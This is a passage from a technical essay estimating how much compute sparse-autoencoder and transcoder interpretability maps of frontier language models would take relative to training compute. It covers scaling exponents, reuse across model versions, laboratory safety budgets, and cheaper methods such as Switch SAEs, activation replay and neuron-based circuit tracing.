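| Features per layer | 100 million to 10 billion | 10,000 times |
| Training tokens per feature | 500 to 15,000 | 30 times |
| Dictionaries per layer (sites × sparsity levels) | 1 to 15 | 15 times |
| Training compute of the model | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 times |
| Layers | 60 to 120 | 2 times |
| Vector length | 7,000 to 14,000 | 2 times |

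The range for tokens per feature comes from real dictionaries. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 530 tokens per feature, and the million-feature dictionaries in Gemma Scope used about 15,000.

The first row is large because the number of tokens increases along with the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured a slower increase for GPT-4, with tokens growing as width to the power 0.65. Applying that rate from their 16-million-feature dictionary upwards reduces the middle case from 100 times the model's training compute to about 24 times. If that trend held at such widths, going from 100 million to 10 billion features would still multiply the compute by 2,000.

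It is also possible to work backwards from the compute available. With 2,500 tokens per feature and one dictionary per layer, the map takes as much compute as the model's training when

M = √(training compute ÷ (3 × 10¹⁰))

This gives 58 million features per layer for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and 183 million for one trained with 10²⁷. Anthropic's judgement therefore still holds for the largest models of 2026 if a layer has more than about 180 million features, which is 15 times the number of live features in Sonnet's largest dictionary. Ten times that number would no longer be enough for the judgement to hold for every frontier model, but a hundred times would.

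### Reinforcement learning and mixtures of experts

Part of the uncertainty comes from what counts as training compute. A laboratory may report compute for pretraining alone, or it may add reinforcement learning. McCandlish's limit covers both. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports pretraining loss for Anthropic's models, but that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so readers can't use it to estimate how much compute that stage used. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP for each stage, a survey map would take 0.5% of the pretraining compute, or 0.26% of the total.

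Reinforcement learning may also add to the work of mapping. It teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, often over long stretches of its own text, and dictionaries trained on web pages might miss what the model learns there. Adding long transcripts to the training text wouldn't change the dictionary's training compute per token, but the subject model would need more compute per token to process them because of attention.

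A developer can add experts to a mixture-of-experts model without raising the compute needed to train it or to make a survey map of it. For Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters, a survey map would take the same share of training compute as for a dense 13-billion-parameter model with the same layers, vectors and training text.

A near-complete map might take a larger fraction of training compute for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense model trained with the same compute. The extra experts give the model more room to store rare facts, and each of those facts may need its own feature. If a mixture with 30 times as many total parameters had even three times as many features per layer, a near-complete map would take nine times as much compute, while the model's training compute would stay the same. Nobody has published a feature count that would show whether this happens.

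### New versions of the same model

Templeton and colleagues describe dictionary learning as a one-time cost that yields millions of features. That is true as long as the model doesn't change, but laboratories now release new versions every few months and keep others for internal use. Anthropic's records include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. Some releases may share a pretraining run. Nesov guesses, for example, that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training.

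If several versions of a model share one pretraining run but each gets a new map, the total mapping compute grows with every version, while most of the training compute is spent only once. Six survey maps trained from scratch would take 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

Reusing dictionaries across versions avoids much of this. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B could reconstruct the activations of its instruction-tuned version well, and the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are fine-tuned copies of the base ones. If each later version needed a tenth of the original text, the six survey maps would take 5.3 × 10²³ + 5 × 5.3 × 10²² = 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 0.8% of the training run. The one-tenth figure is an assumption because the compute used to fine-tune Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries hasn't been published.

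Templeton and colleagues trained the Sonnet dictionaries on activations from the chat version of the model as it processed text resembling its pretraining data, with no chat-format conversations and no images. The features still responded to relevant images. One feature that was active on dialogue and assistants in ordinary text was also active in chats, and when the researchers set it to a strongly negative value, the model stopped presenting itself as an AI and called itself a person. A dictionary can therefore work on kinds of input it never saw in training, though this doesn't show that it would work on a different model.

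A laboratory has to train a new dictionary after each new pretraining run, because the run starts from different random parameters and there is no reason to expect the old directions to match the new model's. Light retraining could also miss a rare new behaviour that investigators want to find, because adding features for it would barely improve a dictionary that already reconstructs most of the activity well. Light retraining doesn't make a near-complete map practical either, since in the middle case a tenth of the original map's compute is still ten times the compute used to train the model.

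### Laboratory safety budgets

OpenAI once promised enough compute to make some large maps. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's interpretability group trained the GPT-4 dictionary. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised compute and OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

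OpenAI's 20% pledge was a share of all the compute it had secured, and it was for all the team's alignment research. It can't be compared directly with the dictionary's 0.4%, which is a share of GPT-4's training compute alone. Still, the dictionary was a small project compared with the pledge.

Outsiders had no good way to track that promise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now proposes that laboratories disclose how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such figures. If these disclosures listed interpretability separately, readers could compare the compute laboratories actually use for it with the compute each kind of map would take.

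A laboratory that set aside 20% of a single model's training compute for mapping would easily have enough compute for a survey map. Under the assumptions in the table of cases, it could instead train one dictionary per layer, each with about 26 million features for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or 82 million for one that took 10²⁷. A dictionary with 82 million features would have five times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, but only a twelfth of the billion per layer assumed in the middle case.

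## Does the fraction rise or fall as models grow?

The fraction falls if researchers accept a less complete map of each larger model, which is roughly what they have done so far. If they want to map larger models as completely as smaller ones, it probably rises, though much more slowly than training compute. The outcome depends mainly on how fast the number of features per layer must grow with model size.

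### The break-even point

Suppose the number of features needed in each layer grows as the model's parameter count, P, to the power a. If a is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as many features per layer. If a is 0.5, it needs about three times as many. The trend in the fraction then follows in five steps:

1. The standard transformer design has about 12 × L × n² parameters, where L is the number of layers and n is the vector length. If L and n grow at the same rate, each grows as P^(1/3), so L × n grows as P^(2/3).
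2. The number of features per layer, M, grows as P^a.
3. The tokens needed for convergence grow as M^0.65, the rate Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, and therefore as P^(0.65a).
4. Dictionary compute is proportional to L × n × M × tokens, so it grows as P^(2/3 + 1.65a).
5. Training compute is proportional to parameters × training tokens. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, summarise research showing that developers get the best performance for their compute by balancing model size and training text. If the two grow in proportion, training compute grows as P².

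Dividing step 4 by step 5 gives

fraction ∝ P^(1.65a − 4/3)

The exponent is zero when a = 1.33 ÷ 1.65 = 0.81. The fraction falls as models grow if a is below this threshold and rises if it is above. Gao and colleagues measured a token exponent of 0.6 for GPT-2 small, which would make the threshold 0.83.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained with dense arithmetic has an additional factor of L from its extra decoders, which adds 1/3 to the exponent:

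CLT fraction ∝ P^(1.65a − 1)

The break-even point is then 0.61. It falls further, to 0.47, if the number of training tokens depends on the CLT's total features instead of its features per layer. Ideal sparse kernels remove the factor of L and return a CLT's break-even point to 0.81. For single-layer dictionaries, they cut compute by at most a factor of six at any model size, so they lower the fraction without changing its trend.

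### A model ten times larger

A model with ten times the parameters has 10^(1/3) = 2.15 times as many layers, vectors 2.15 times as long, and 100 times the training compute. The table shows how much each quantity changes for two values of a.

| Quantity | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × vector length | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Features per layer | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Tokens per dictionary | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
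| Compute for single-layer dictionaries | 31 times | 207 times |
| Training compute of the model | 100 times | 100 times |
| Fraction, single-layer dictionaries | 0.31 times | 2.1 times |
| Fraction, CLT with dense arithmetic | 0.67 times | 4.5 times |

If a set of single-layer dictionaries took 1% of the smaller model's training compute, an equally good set would take 0.31% of the larger model's compute in the first case and 2.1% in the second.

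At a = 1, the fraction for single-layer dictionaries rises gradually, doubling while training compute grows a hundredfold. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the fraction would rise by about 29% a year, and mapping compute would grow more than sixfold a year.

### How fast does the number of features grow?

Gao and colleagues provide the only evidence from a model family that includes a frontier model of its time. They trained dictionaries with 32 active features per token on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and the exponent was worse, so each increase in dictionary width reduced the error by a smaller percentage. They plotted this result but didn't calculate a from it.

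The worse exponent implies that *a* isn't constant. Suppose, for illustration, that error falls as M^(−0.20) for a small model and M^(−0.16) for a large one. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many features for the small model and 76 times as many for the large one, so the gap between the numbers of features they need grows as the target error falls.

Other measurements allow a rough estimate. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), a study of the damage done by storing activations at low precision, includes dictionaries for seven sizes of Pythia, an open model family. Every dictionary had eight features for each number in the model's vectors, with 64 active per token. The share of variance the dictionaries left unexplained rose with each increase in model size, from 0.143 at 70 million parameters to 0.282 at 12 billion.

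Estimating a from these results requires knowing how much extra width would undo the rise in error. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, measured the effect of width using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. About five-sixths of the way through each model, error fell roughly as M^(−0.15), close to the exponent of 0.181 that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4 at a similar depth. Applying 0.15 to the Pythia models with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters gives:

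- Growth in parameters: 12 ÷ 1.4 = 8.6 times
- Growth in dictionary width: 40,960 ÷ 16,384 = 2.5 times
- Growth in error: 0.282 ÷ 0.222 = 1.27 times
- Extra width needed to undo it: 1.27^(1/0.15) = 4.9 times
- Total width needed: 2.5 × 4.9 = 12.3 times
- a = log 12.3 ÷ log 8.6 = 1.2

Using GPT-4's exponent instead gives 1.0. The estimate would be higher in the middle layers, where Zaher and colleagues found that extra width helps less. The estimate would be too high if the wider Pythia dictionaries were less fully trained than the narrower ones.

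Koriagin and colleagues compared Qwen3 models using dictionaries of the same width and training length. A dictionary with about 32,000 features, 32 of them active per token, explained 79.6% of the variance for Qwen3-1.7B but only 74.3% for Qwen3-8B. On Llama 3.1 8B, each doubling of width added 2 to 3 points. At that rate, closing the 5.3-point gap would take 1.8 to 2.7 doublings, so *a* would be between 0.8 and 1.2. If the gains shrink with each doubling, as they did on Llama, it would take about three doublings and *a* would be about 1.3.

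In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) counted interpretable features instead of measuring error. For each token, they picked the layer that most influenced the model's prediction, then trained one dictionary per model on the selected activations. They found 433 features in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 14,022 in Llama 3.1 8B, or 32 times as many features for 16 times as many parameters. They conclude that larger models contain more separable factors.

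That comparison mixes two model families, which give very different values of a when measured separately. The count rose 2.6 times between the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, which implies that a is about 0.5. It rose 31 times between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, which implies that a is about 1.3. The dictionaries also limited the counts, because the larger Llama model's dictionary was only twice as wide as the smaller one's.

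There is also a theoretical reason to expect a value near 1. Sengupta and colleagues cite a finding that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. If each feature stands for a fixed amount of knowledge, the total number of features grows in proportion to P. If the features were divided evenly among the layers, a would be 2/3. But many features recur in later dictionaries, and if every layer needed all the features, a would be 1.

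| Evidence | What stays fixed | Calculated a |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 to 12 billion parameters | Features per number in the vector; 64 active features | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion | Width; 32 active features | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Llama, 1 to 8 billion, feature counts | Features per number in the vector | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion, feature counts | Features per number in the vector | 1.3 |
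| Knowledge stored per parameter | Knowledge per feature | 0.67 to 1 |

The error measurements deserve more weight than the feature counts, and they suggest that *a* is at least 0.81, the break-even point. The fraction needed for equal reconstruction quality therefore probably rises with model size. The evidence of a rise is clearer for CLTs trained with dense arithmetic, which have a lower break-even point, if their features grow at the same rate.

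### What could make these estimates wrong?

Small differences in measured error have a large effect on the estimate of a. At an exponent of 0.15, correcting a 5% higher error takes 38% more features. Massive activations, a few extremely large values in a model's vectors that can dominate the average, can easily make errors differ by that much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports two error measures for 44 released dictionaries. For two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the measure meant to reflect ordinary content was 5.6% higher than the total error. If massive activations distort the results by different amounts in small and large models, the estimate of a could easily shift by 0.1 or 0.2.

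The estimates from Pythia and Qwen3 also hold the number of active features constant. Larger models may use more concepts at once, and would then need more active features as well as wider dictionaries. Allowing more active features would reduce the extra width needed and lower a, but the maps would be harder to read and the attribution graphs would take more compute to build.

Sometimes widening a dictionary cannot reduce its error to the target. Zaher and colleagues fitted an error floor, like the irreducible error in the GPT-4 results, at six Gemma 2 layers that had enough dictionary widths to test this. The floor was higher in layers where activations formed more complex shapes. In dictionaries they trained on artificial data, curvature mainly affected the remaining error, while the number of dimensions mainly affected how quickly error fell with width. If larger models have higher floors,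 this kind of dictionary may be unable to map them as accurately as smaller ones.

Reconstruction error may also be a poor guide to the number of concepts found. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) considered concepts that occupy a curve or surface, such as a circle, instead of a single direction. A dictionary can keep reducing its error by using more and more features to cover the curve or surface of a common concept, which can leave few for rare concepts. In one of their simulations, a dictionary with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct concepts.

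This would raise a. In the mathematical version of Michaud and colleagues' model, the number of concepts found can grow as slowly as M^0.67 if concepts become rare at the rate used in the simulation. A model with ten times as many concepts would then need about 32 times as many features to cover them (10^(1/0.67)). Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. Their dictionaries stopped adding features to a curve or surface much sooner when the artificial data also varied in strength, as real activations may.

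All the numerical estimates come from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Extending them to a frontier model assumes that the trend continues over at least another tenfold increase in size.

### Testing the other assumptions

The token exponent of 0.65 cannot hold indefinitely, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If tokens instead grow in proportion to features, dictionary compute grows as P^(2/3 + 2a), and the break-even values of a fall to 0.67 for single-layer dictionaries and 0.5 for CLTs.

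Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that tokens may already need to grow this fast. In their fitted formula, the loss from limited width shrinks as M^(−0.486) and the loss from limited text as N^(−0.477), where N is the number of training tokens. For both to shrink at the same rate, N must grow as M^(0.486/0.477), or about M^1.02. This exponent is approximate and isn't directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' exponent for training to convergence.

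The assumption about model shape is reasonably accurate over a wide range of sizes. *Qwen-Scope* lists 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers for the 27-billion-parameter one. The number of layers grew 2.7 times and the vector length 2.5 times, so their product grew 6.7 times, compared with the 5.7 times that the cube-root rule predicts. But going from 2 to 9 billion parameters doubled the vector length and added only a third more layers, while going from 9 to 27 billion doubled the number of layers and made the vectors only 25% longer. A CLT's fraction can therefore jump between neighbouring models in the same family.

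Training a model on more text than the compute-optimal amount lowers the fraction, provided the dictionary doesn't need more features as a result. Tripling the text would then cut the fraction to a third. But the extra text could teach the model more rare concepts. If the number of features grew in proportion to the training text, and dictionary tokens in proportion to features, tripling the text would increase dictionary compute ninefold and triple the fraction.

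Developers also tend to train small models on more text per parameter than large ones, which affects the trend. Gemma 2 27B has 13 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, excluding embeddings, but was trained on only 6.5 times as much text. If training text grows as P^b, the break-even point is (b + 1/3) ÷ 1.65 for single-layer dictionaries and b ÷ 1.65 for CLTs. For Gemma 2, b is log 6.5 ÷ log 13 = 0.73. The fraction rises if a is above the break-even point shown in the table.

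| Growth of the model's training text | Single-layer, tokens ∝ features^0.65 | Single-layer, tokens ∝ features | Dense CLT, tokens ∝ features^0.65 | Dense CLT, tokens ∝ features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to parameters | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| As in Gemma 2 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Same text for every size | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Within a family of models trained on the same text, the fraction would almost certainly rise with size. Training compute would grow only because of the added parameters, while the dictionaries would have to cover more layers and longer vectors and include more features.

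### Fixed-width dictionaries

Researchers often set dictionary width by a simple rule instead of aiming for a fixed error. For ordinary dense models, *Qwen-Scope* uses dictionaries with 16 features for every number in the vector. Under that rule, a is 1/3. If the number of dictionary tokens also stays fixed, dictionary compute grows as P and training compute as P², so the fraction falls to a tenth when the model is ten times larger.

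Gemma Scope 2 used the same two widths on every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, so a = 0. If every dictionary trained on the same number of tokens, a tenfold increase in model size would cut the fraction by a factor of 10^(4/3), or about 22.

In the Pythia results, the unexplained share of variance nearly doubled between the smallest and largest models when width was a fixed multiple of vector length. A laboratory that follows this rule can truthfully report that mapping takes a shrinking share of its training compute, even though its maps leave out more of each new model. Outsiders would need both the compute and the reconstruction error at a fixed number of active features to judge the trend.

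Labelling scales differently because its compute depends on the total number of features, L × M, which grows as P^(1/3 + a). If the labelling model stays the same size, the fraction of compute spent on labelling falls unless a is above 1.67, which is well above all the estimates given earlier. If the laboratory always labels with a model as large as the subject model, the threshold drops to 0.67.

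### The trend for attribution graphs

For attribution graphs, model size cancels out. A full graph takes about 2 × L0 × P × T² FLOP, where L0 counts active features across all layers and T is the number of tokens in the prompt. Training takes 6 × P × D_train FLOP, so

full graph ÷ training = L0 × T² ÷ (3 × D_train)

For a graph limited to 7,500 features, the ratio is

capped graph ÷ training = 2,500 × T ÷ D_train

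A larger model increases the compute needed for each backward pass and each training step by the same factor. The graph's share of training compute falls over time because developers train larger models on more text. If L0 stays the same, training on ten times as much text reduces the share for a graph of the same prompt to a tenth.

Longer prompts raise the share again. The table compares a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion, both with 200 active features per token. It shows how many graphs would take as much compute as training each model.

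| Model and prompt | Full graphs | Capped graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens | 150,000 | 4 million |
| 100 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens | 1.5 million | 40 million |
| 100 billion parameters, 10,000 tokens | 15,000 | 4 million |

For a capped graph, a prompt ten times longer exactly offsets the larger training run. A prompt 3.2 times longer is enough for a full graph, because the graph's compute grows with the square of the prompt's length. Moving from short questions to reasoning transcripts of thousands of tokens can therefore outweigh several generations of growth in training text.

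L0, the number of active features per token, may rise too. If each layer keeps the same number of active features, the total grows with depth, and a model ten times larger has 2.15 times as many. The share for a full graph then falls to 22% of its earlier value instead of 10%, and a prompt only 2.15 times longer cancels the decline. A capped graph takes no more compute when L0 rises, but it traces a smaller part of the model's activity.

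## How far can cheaper methods cut the bill?

In the middle case for a frontier model, a near-complete map takes about 100 times as much compute as training the model. Combining more efficient methods could reduce that to about 17% of training compute, if the savings measured on small models carry over to frontier models and researchers accept dictionaries at only one layer in ten. Using the model's own neurons instead of dictionary features would eliminate dictionary training, but researchers disagree about how much of a model its neurons explain.

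### Cheaper dictionary training

Sparse kernels can skip most of the arithmetic in five of the six matrix products used to train an SAE. The sixth is the encoder's forward pass, which has to compare every activation vector with every feature to find out which features are active. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, shrink that step by dividing the dictionary into small "expert" SAEs. A router, which is one small matrix, gives each expert a probability for the incoming vector, and only the most probable expert processes it. With M features divided among N experts, dense training takes about

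12 × (M ÷ N) × vector length FLOP per token

instead of 12 × M × vector length. An extra loss term keeps the load roughly even across the experts.

Mudide and colleagues trained these Switch SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, using 820 million tokens and 32 active features per vector. The Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more features. This is because a concept can appear in activations that go to different experts, and each of those experts then needs its own copy of the feature. Between 5% and 10% of the Switch SAEs' features had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary, while the ordinary SAEs had none. The extra features take up memory, and the work of labelling them offsets some of the saving. The gap in feature count narrowed as the dictionaries grew, and Mudide and colleagues think it may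 be negligible at large scale.

The method worked well on the residual stream, including in a test on Gemma 2 2B, but less well on MLP and attention outputs. It may therefore help less with circuit tracing, because transcoders have to predict MLP outputs.

Better starting values also shorten training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes initializing each feature's encoder to the direction of one of the model's own neurons, plus a little noise. On Gemma 3 4B, transcoders trained this way reached the same loss sooner and had fewer dead features.

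Several layers could also share one dictionary. If one dictionary replaced ten and trained on as many activations as one of them, it would take a tenth of the compute, memory and labels. The compute saving would disappear if it needed ten times as many activations. The evidence on whether layers are similar enough is mixed. The crosscoder research found that most features' directions differ between layers, but Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Sharing may therefore work better for the directions that features write than for those they read.

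### Less memory

Storing numbers with fewer bits doesn't change the FLOP count, but it saves memory and time. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire) compared eleven combinations of precision for the weights, matrix products and running averages kept by the Adam training algorithm. For a dictionary with 262,144 features on Gemma 2 2B, training with 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages used 45% of the memory of full 32-bit training and ran 1.41 times as fast.

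Recomputing the largest intermediate results in blocks, instead of storing them, halved the memory again but made each step 30% to 40% slower. With both changes, a dictionary with just over a million features fitted on one H100 alongside the subject model. Each batch of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about 425 hours, or 18 days. By the FLOP formula, the same training would take 129 hours at half of peak speed. The timed run lasted only 200 steps, and chanind-goodfire measured quality only for dictionaries with up to about half as many features.

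The 8-bit averages hurt reconstruction most on rare, unusually large activations. Gemma 2 2B's activations on tokens at the start of a sequence are about 14 times their usual size. Training had excluded these tokens, and the reconstruction error on them was 23 times as high with 8-bit averages as with full precision. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates aren't always lost, reduced that ratio to 2.1 and added 1.6% to the training time. The problem didn't show up on a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks.

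For JumpReLU dictionaries, 8-bit averages also raised the number of active features per token from 17 to 70, and the training loss showed no sign of the problem. In a single shorter run, keeping full-precision averages for the activation thresholds largely fixed this.

chanind-goodfire tested only SAEs, but the same change could help with CLTs, which are harder to fit in memory. It would reduce the requirement from 10 bytes per parameter to 4, so Anthropic's example CLT for Gemma 2 9B would fit on 21 H100s instead of 51.

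### Less storage

Gemma Scope's activations filled 20 pebibytes because its dictionaries trained on billions of distinct vectors. Koriagin and colleagues tested whether replaying a smaller set many times would work as well. Their main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B had 96 runs, which combined four dictionary widths, three training lengths and eight buffer sizes. The smallest buffer held 1/128 as many activations as the run had training tokens, and the largest held one for every token. Runs with the same width and length trained for the same number of steps, so they differed only in how many distinct activations they used.

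The variance explained rose quickly as the buffer grew and then levelled off. The table shows the smallest buffer that came within 0.5 points of the best result in the longest runs, which trained on 1.28 billion tokens. Storing a separate activation for every token would have taken 9.5 tebibytes.

| Width | Distinct activations needed | Times each was used | Storage (tebibytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
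| 16K | 20 million | 64 | 0.15 |
| 32K | 40 million | 32 | 0.30 |
| 64K | 80 million | 16 | 0.60 |
| 128K | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 |

Doubling the width doubles the number of distinct activations needed. If a concept appears on a share p of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from a buffer of U activations is

(1 − p)^U

Wider dictionaries have room for rarer concepts, which are more likely to be missing from a small buffer. Replay gives the dictionary more practice on the concepts in the buffer, but it can't add new ones. Koriagin and colleagues describe the declining value of repetition with an effective number of activations:

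N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R is the number of repeats after the first use, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. In the fit, each doubling of width reduces R* by about 31%.

Every row of the table works out to about 1,220 distinct activations per feature, which gives a rough rule for other dictionaries. Gemma Scope's 131K-wide dictionaries were each trained on 8 billion tokens, so with replay they would have needed about a fiftieth of the storage. A survey map of a frontier model, with 366,000 features per dictionary and 8 billion tokens, would need about an eighteenth. The near-complete map in the middle case has only 2,500 training tokens per feature, so replay would only halve its storage.

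The saving held up at other layers, on three sizes of Qwen3, and on mathematical text and Python code. The saving shrinks if researchers want results closer to the best. With a limit of 0.25 points instead of 0.5, the 128K-wide dictionary needed a quarter of the full storage in the 640-million-token runs.

Variance explained also gives little weight to rare concepts. A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of being missing from a buffer of 20 million activations, but would appear about 13 times among 1.28 billion. A safety team looking for rare behaviour would have to add relevant text to the buffer.

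Replay can save compute as well, because the subject model has to produce fewer activations. Consider one 131K-wide dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 billion tokens:

- Running the subject model: 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token
- Training the dictionary: 5.6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token
- Fresh activations throughout: 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- One-fiftieth as many activations, replayed: 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The total falls by a factor of 3.7, but a large suite would save almost nothing because hundreds of dictionaries already share each stored activation. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running time.

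### Dictionaries at a few layers

The residual stream at any layer contains everything that later layers use. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* relies on this to find circuits with only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart. Training a 131K-wide dictionary for every site and layer of Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens takes 5.95 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training just four dictionaries on the residual stream takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 33 times less.

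The method searches for the smallest set of features that preserves the model's performance on a task. It learns a mask that keeps some features and sets the rest to their average values. One circuit with fewer than 20 features recovered 95% of the model's performance. The SAEs had no error terms to restore what they failed to reconstruct, so all the information had to pass through the features.

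In one task, the model read Python code that looked up a name in a table of ages. If the name wasn't in the table, the correct output was an error message. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, which suggested a way to fool the model. The researchers swapped the names and ages, so the requested name still appeared in the code but could no longer be used to look up an entry. The correct output was now an error message, but the model gave the start of that message a probability of only 8%.

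Such a circuit shows which information matters at each of the four layers, but not where or how the model computed it. The method also works poorly when information has to travel a long way unchanged. On a task that involved remembering names, every SAE needed a feature for every name, so the circuits grew large. Each task also needs its own mask, trained on a set of similar prompts, whereas an attribution graph needs only one prompt.

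### Tracing the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid training dictionaries entirely by tracing circuits through the neurons of the MLP layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "the parents are". For each type of sentence, they ranked the neurons or features on 300 pairs of prompts, then tested circuits of different sizes on 40 more. They set everything outside a circuit to its average value and measured

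faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) ÷ (full model − nothing)

where each term is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, and "nothing" means that every neuron or feature is at its average value.

Earlier comparisons often used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The team also replaced Integrated Gradients, the usual way of scoring importance, with RelP. Integrated Gradients took ten backward passes in their setup, while RelP needs only one because it freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the prompt. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and the neuron circuits were about as small as those made from SAE features.

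Arora and colleagues also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 that formed groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin", much like those Anthropic found with a CLT in a different model. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

This also reduces the compute needed for each graph. If each of the 257 neurons needs its own pass, plus one pass to score them all, the graph takes about 258 passes, compared with up to 7,500 for a capped transcoder graph. The first version of the software ran these passes one after another and used the chips inefficiently, but ADAG largely fixed this.

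### Are transcoder features mostly neurons?

Laboratories pay to train many features that are close copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calls a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features were a minority, but in later layers they typically accounted for about half of all activity or more. In the Gemma 3 models, their share of activity two-thirds of the way through the model rose from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion.

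The other features were less reliable. When the researchers trained two transcoders from different random starting points, most features in one had no close match in the other, and those that did were often neuron features. Widening the transcoders from 32,000 to 1 million features increased the number that reappeared from 9,800 to only 22,000. At a fixed number of training tokens, the wider transcoders used 32 times as much compute to produce 2.2 times as many stable features. The layer had 20,480 neuron directions, counting positive and negative activations separately.

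Transcoders still did better on some tests. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best-matching neurons almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, the rate for neurons was 20%. Transcoders also reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Neurons preserved the model's predictions better, but only after the researchers had trained a small correction for each layer, so this use of neurons still requires some training.

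The paper also itemises its compute use, which few others do. Its experiments ran on Nvidia H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s but have more memory.

| Work | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| Transcoder experiments on one layer of Gemma 3 4B | 300 |
| Five sets of transcoders for every layer of the same model | 140 |
| Experiments with JumpReLU transcoders | 225 to 350 |
| Classification and phrase tests | 105 |
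| Testing how readable the features are | 40 |
| Attribution graphs | 65 |
| Other analyses | About 20 |

These items add up to between 895 and 1,020 hours, slightly below the stated total of 1,000 to 1,200. Training transcoders took about three-quarters of the time. Most single-layer runs took about 3 hours. For a transcoder with 262,144 features, the FLOP formula gives 2.2 hours for training plus roughly another hour for running the subject model, which is close to the actual time in this case.

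### The dispute over neurons

Cammarata makes the broadest argument for neurons, that most of them were readable all along. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs had grown out of each other. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

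*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92% of its expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

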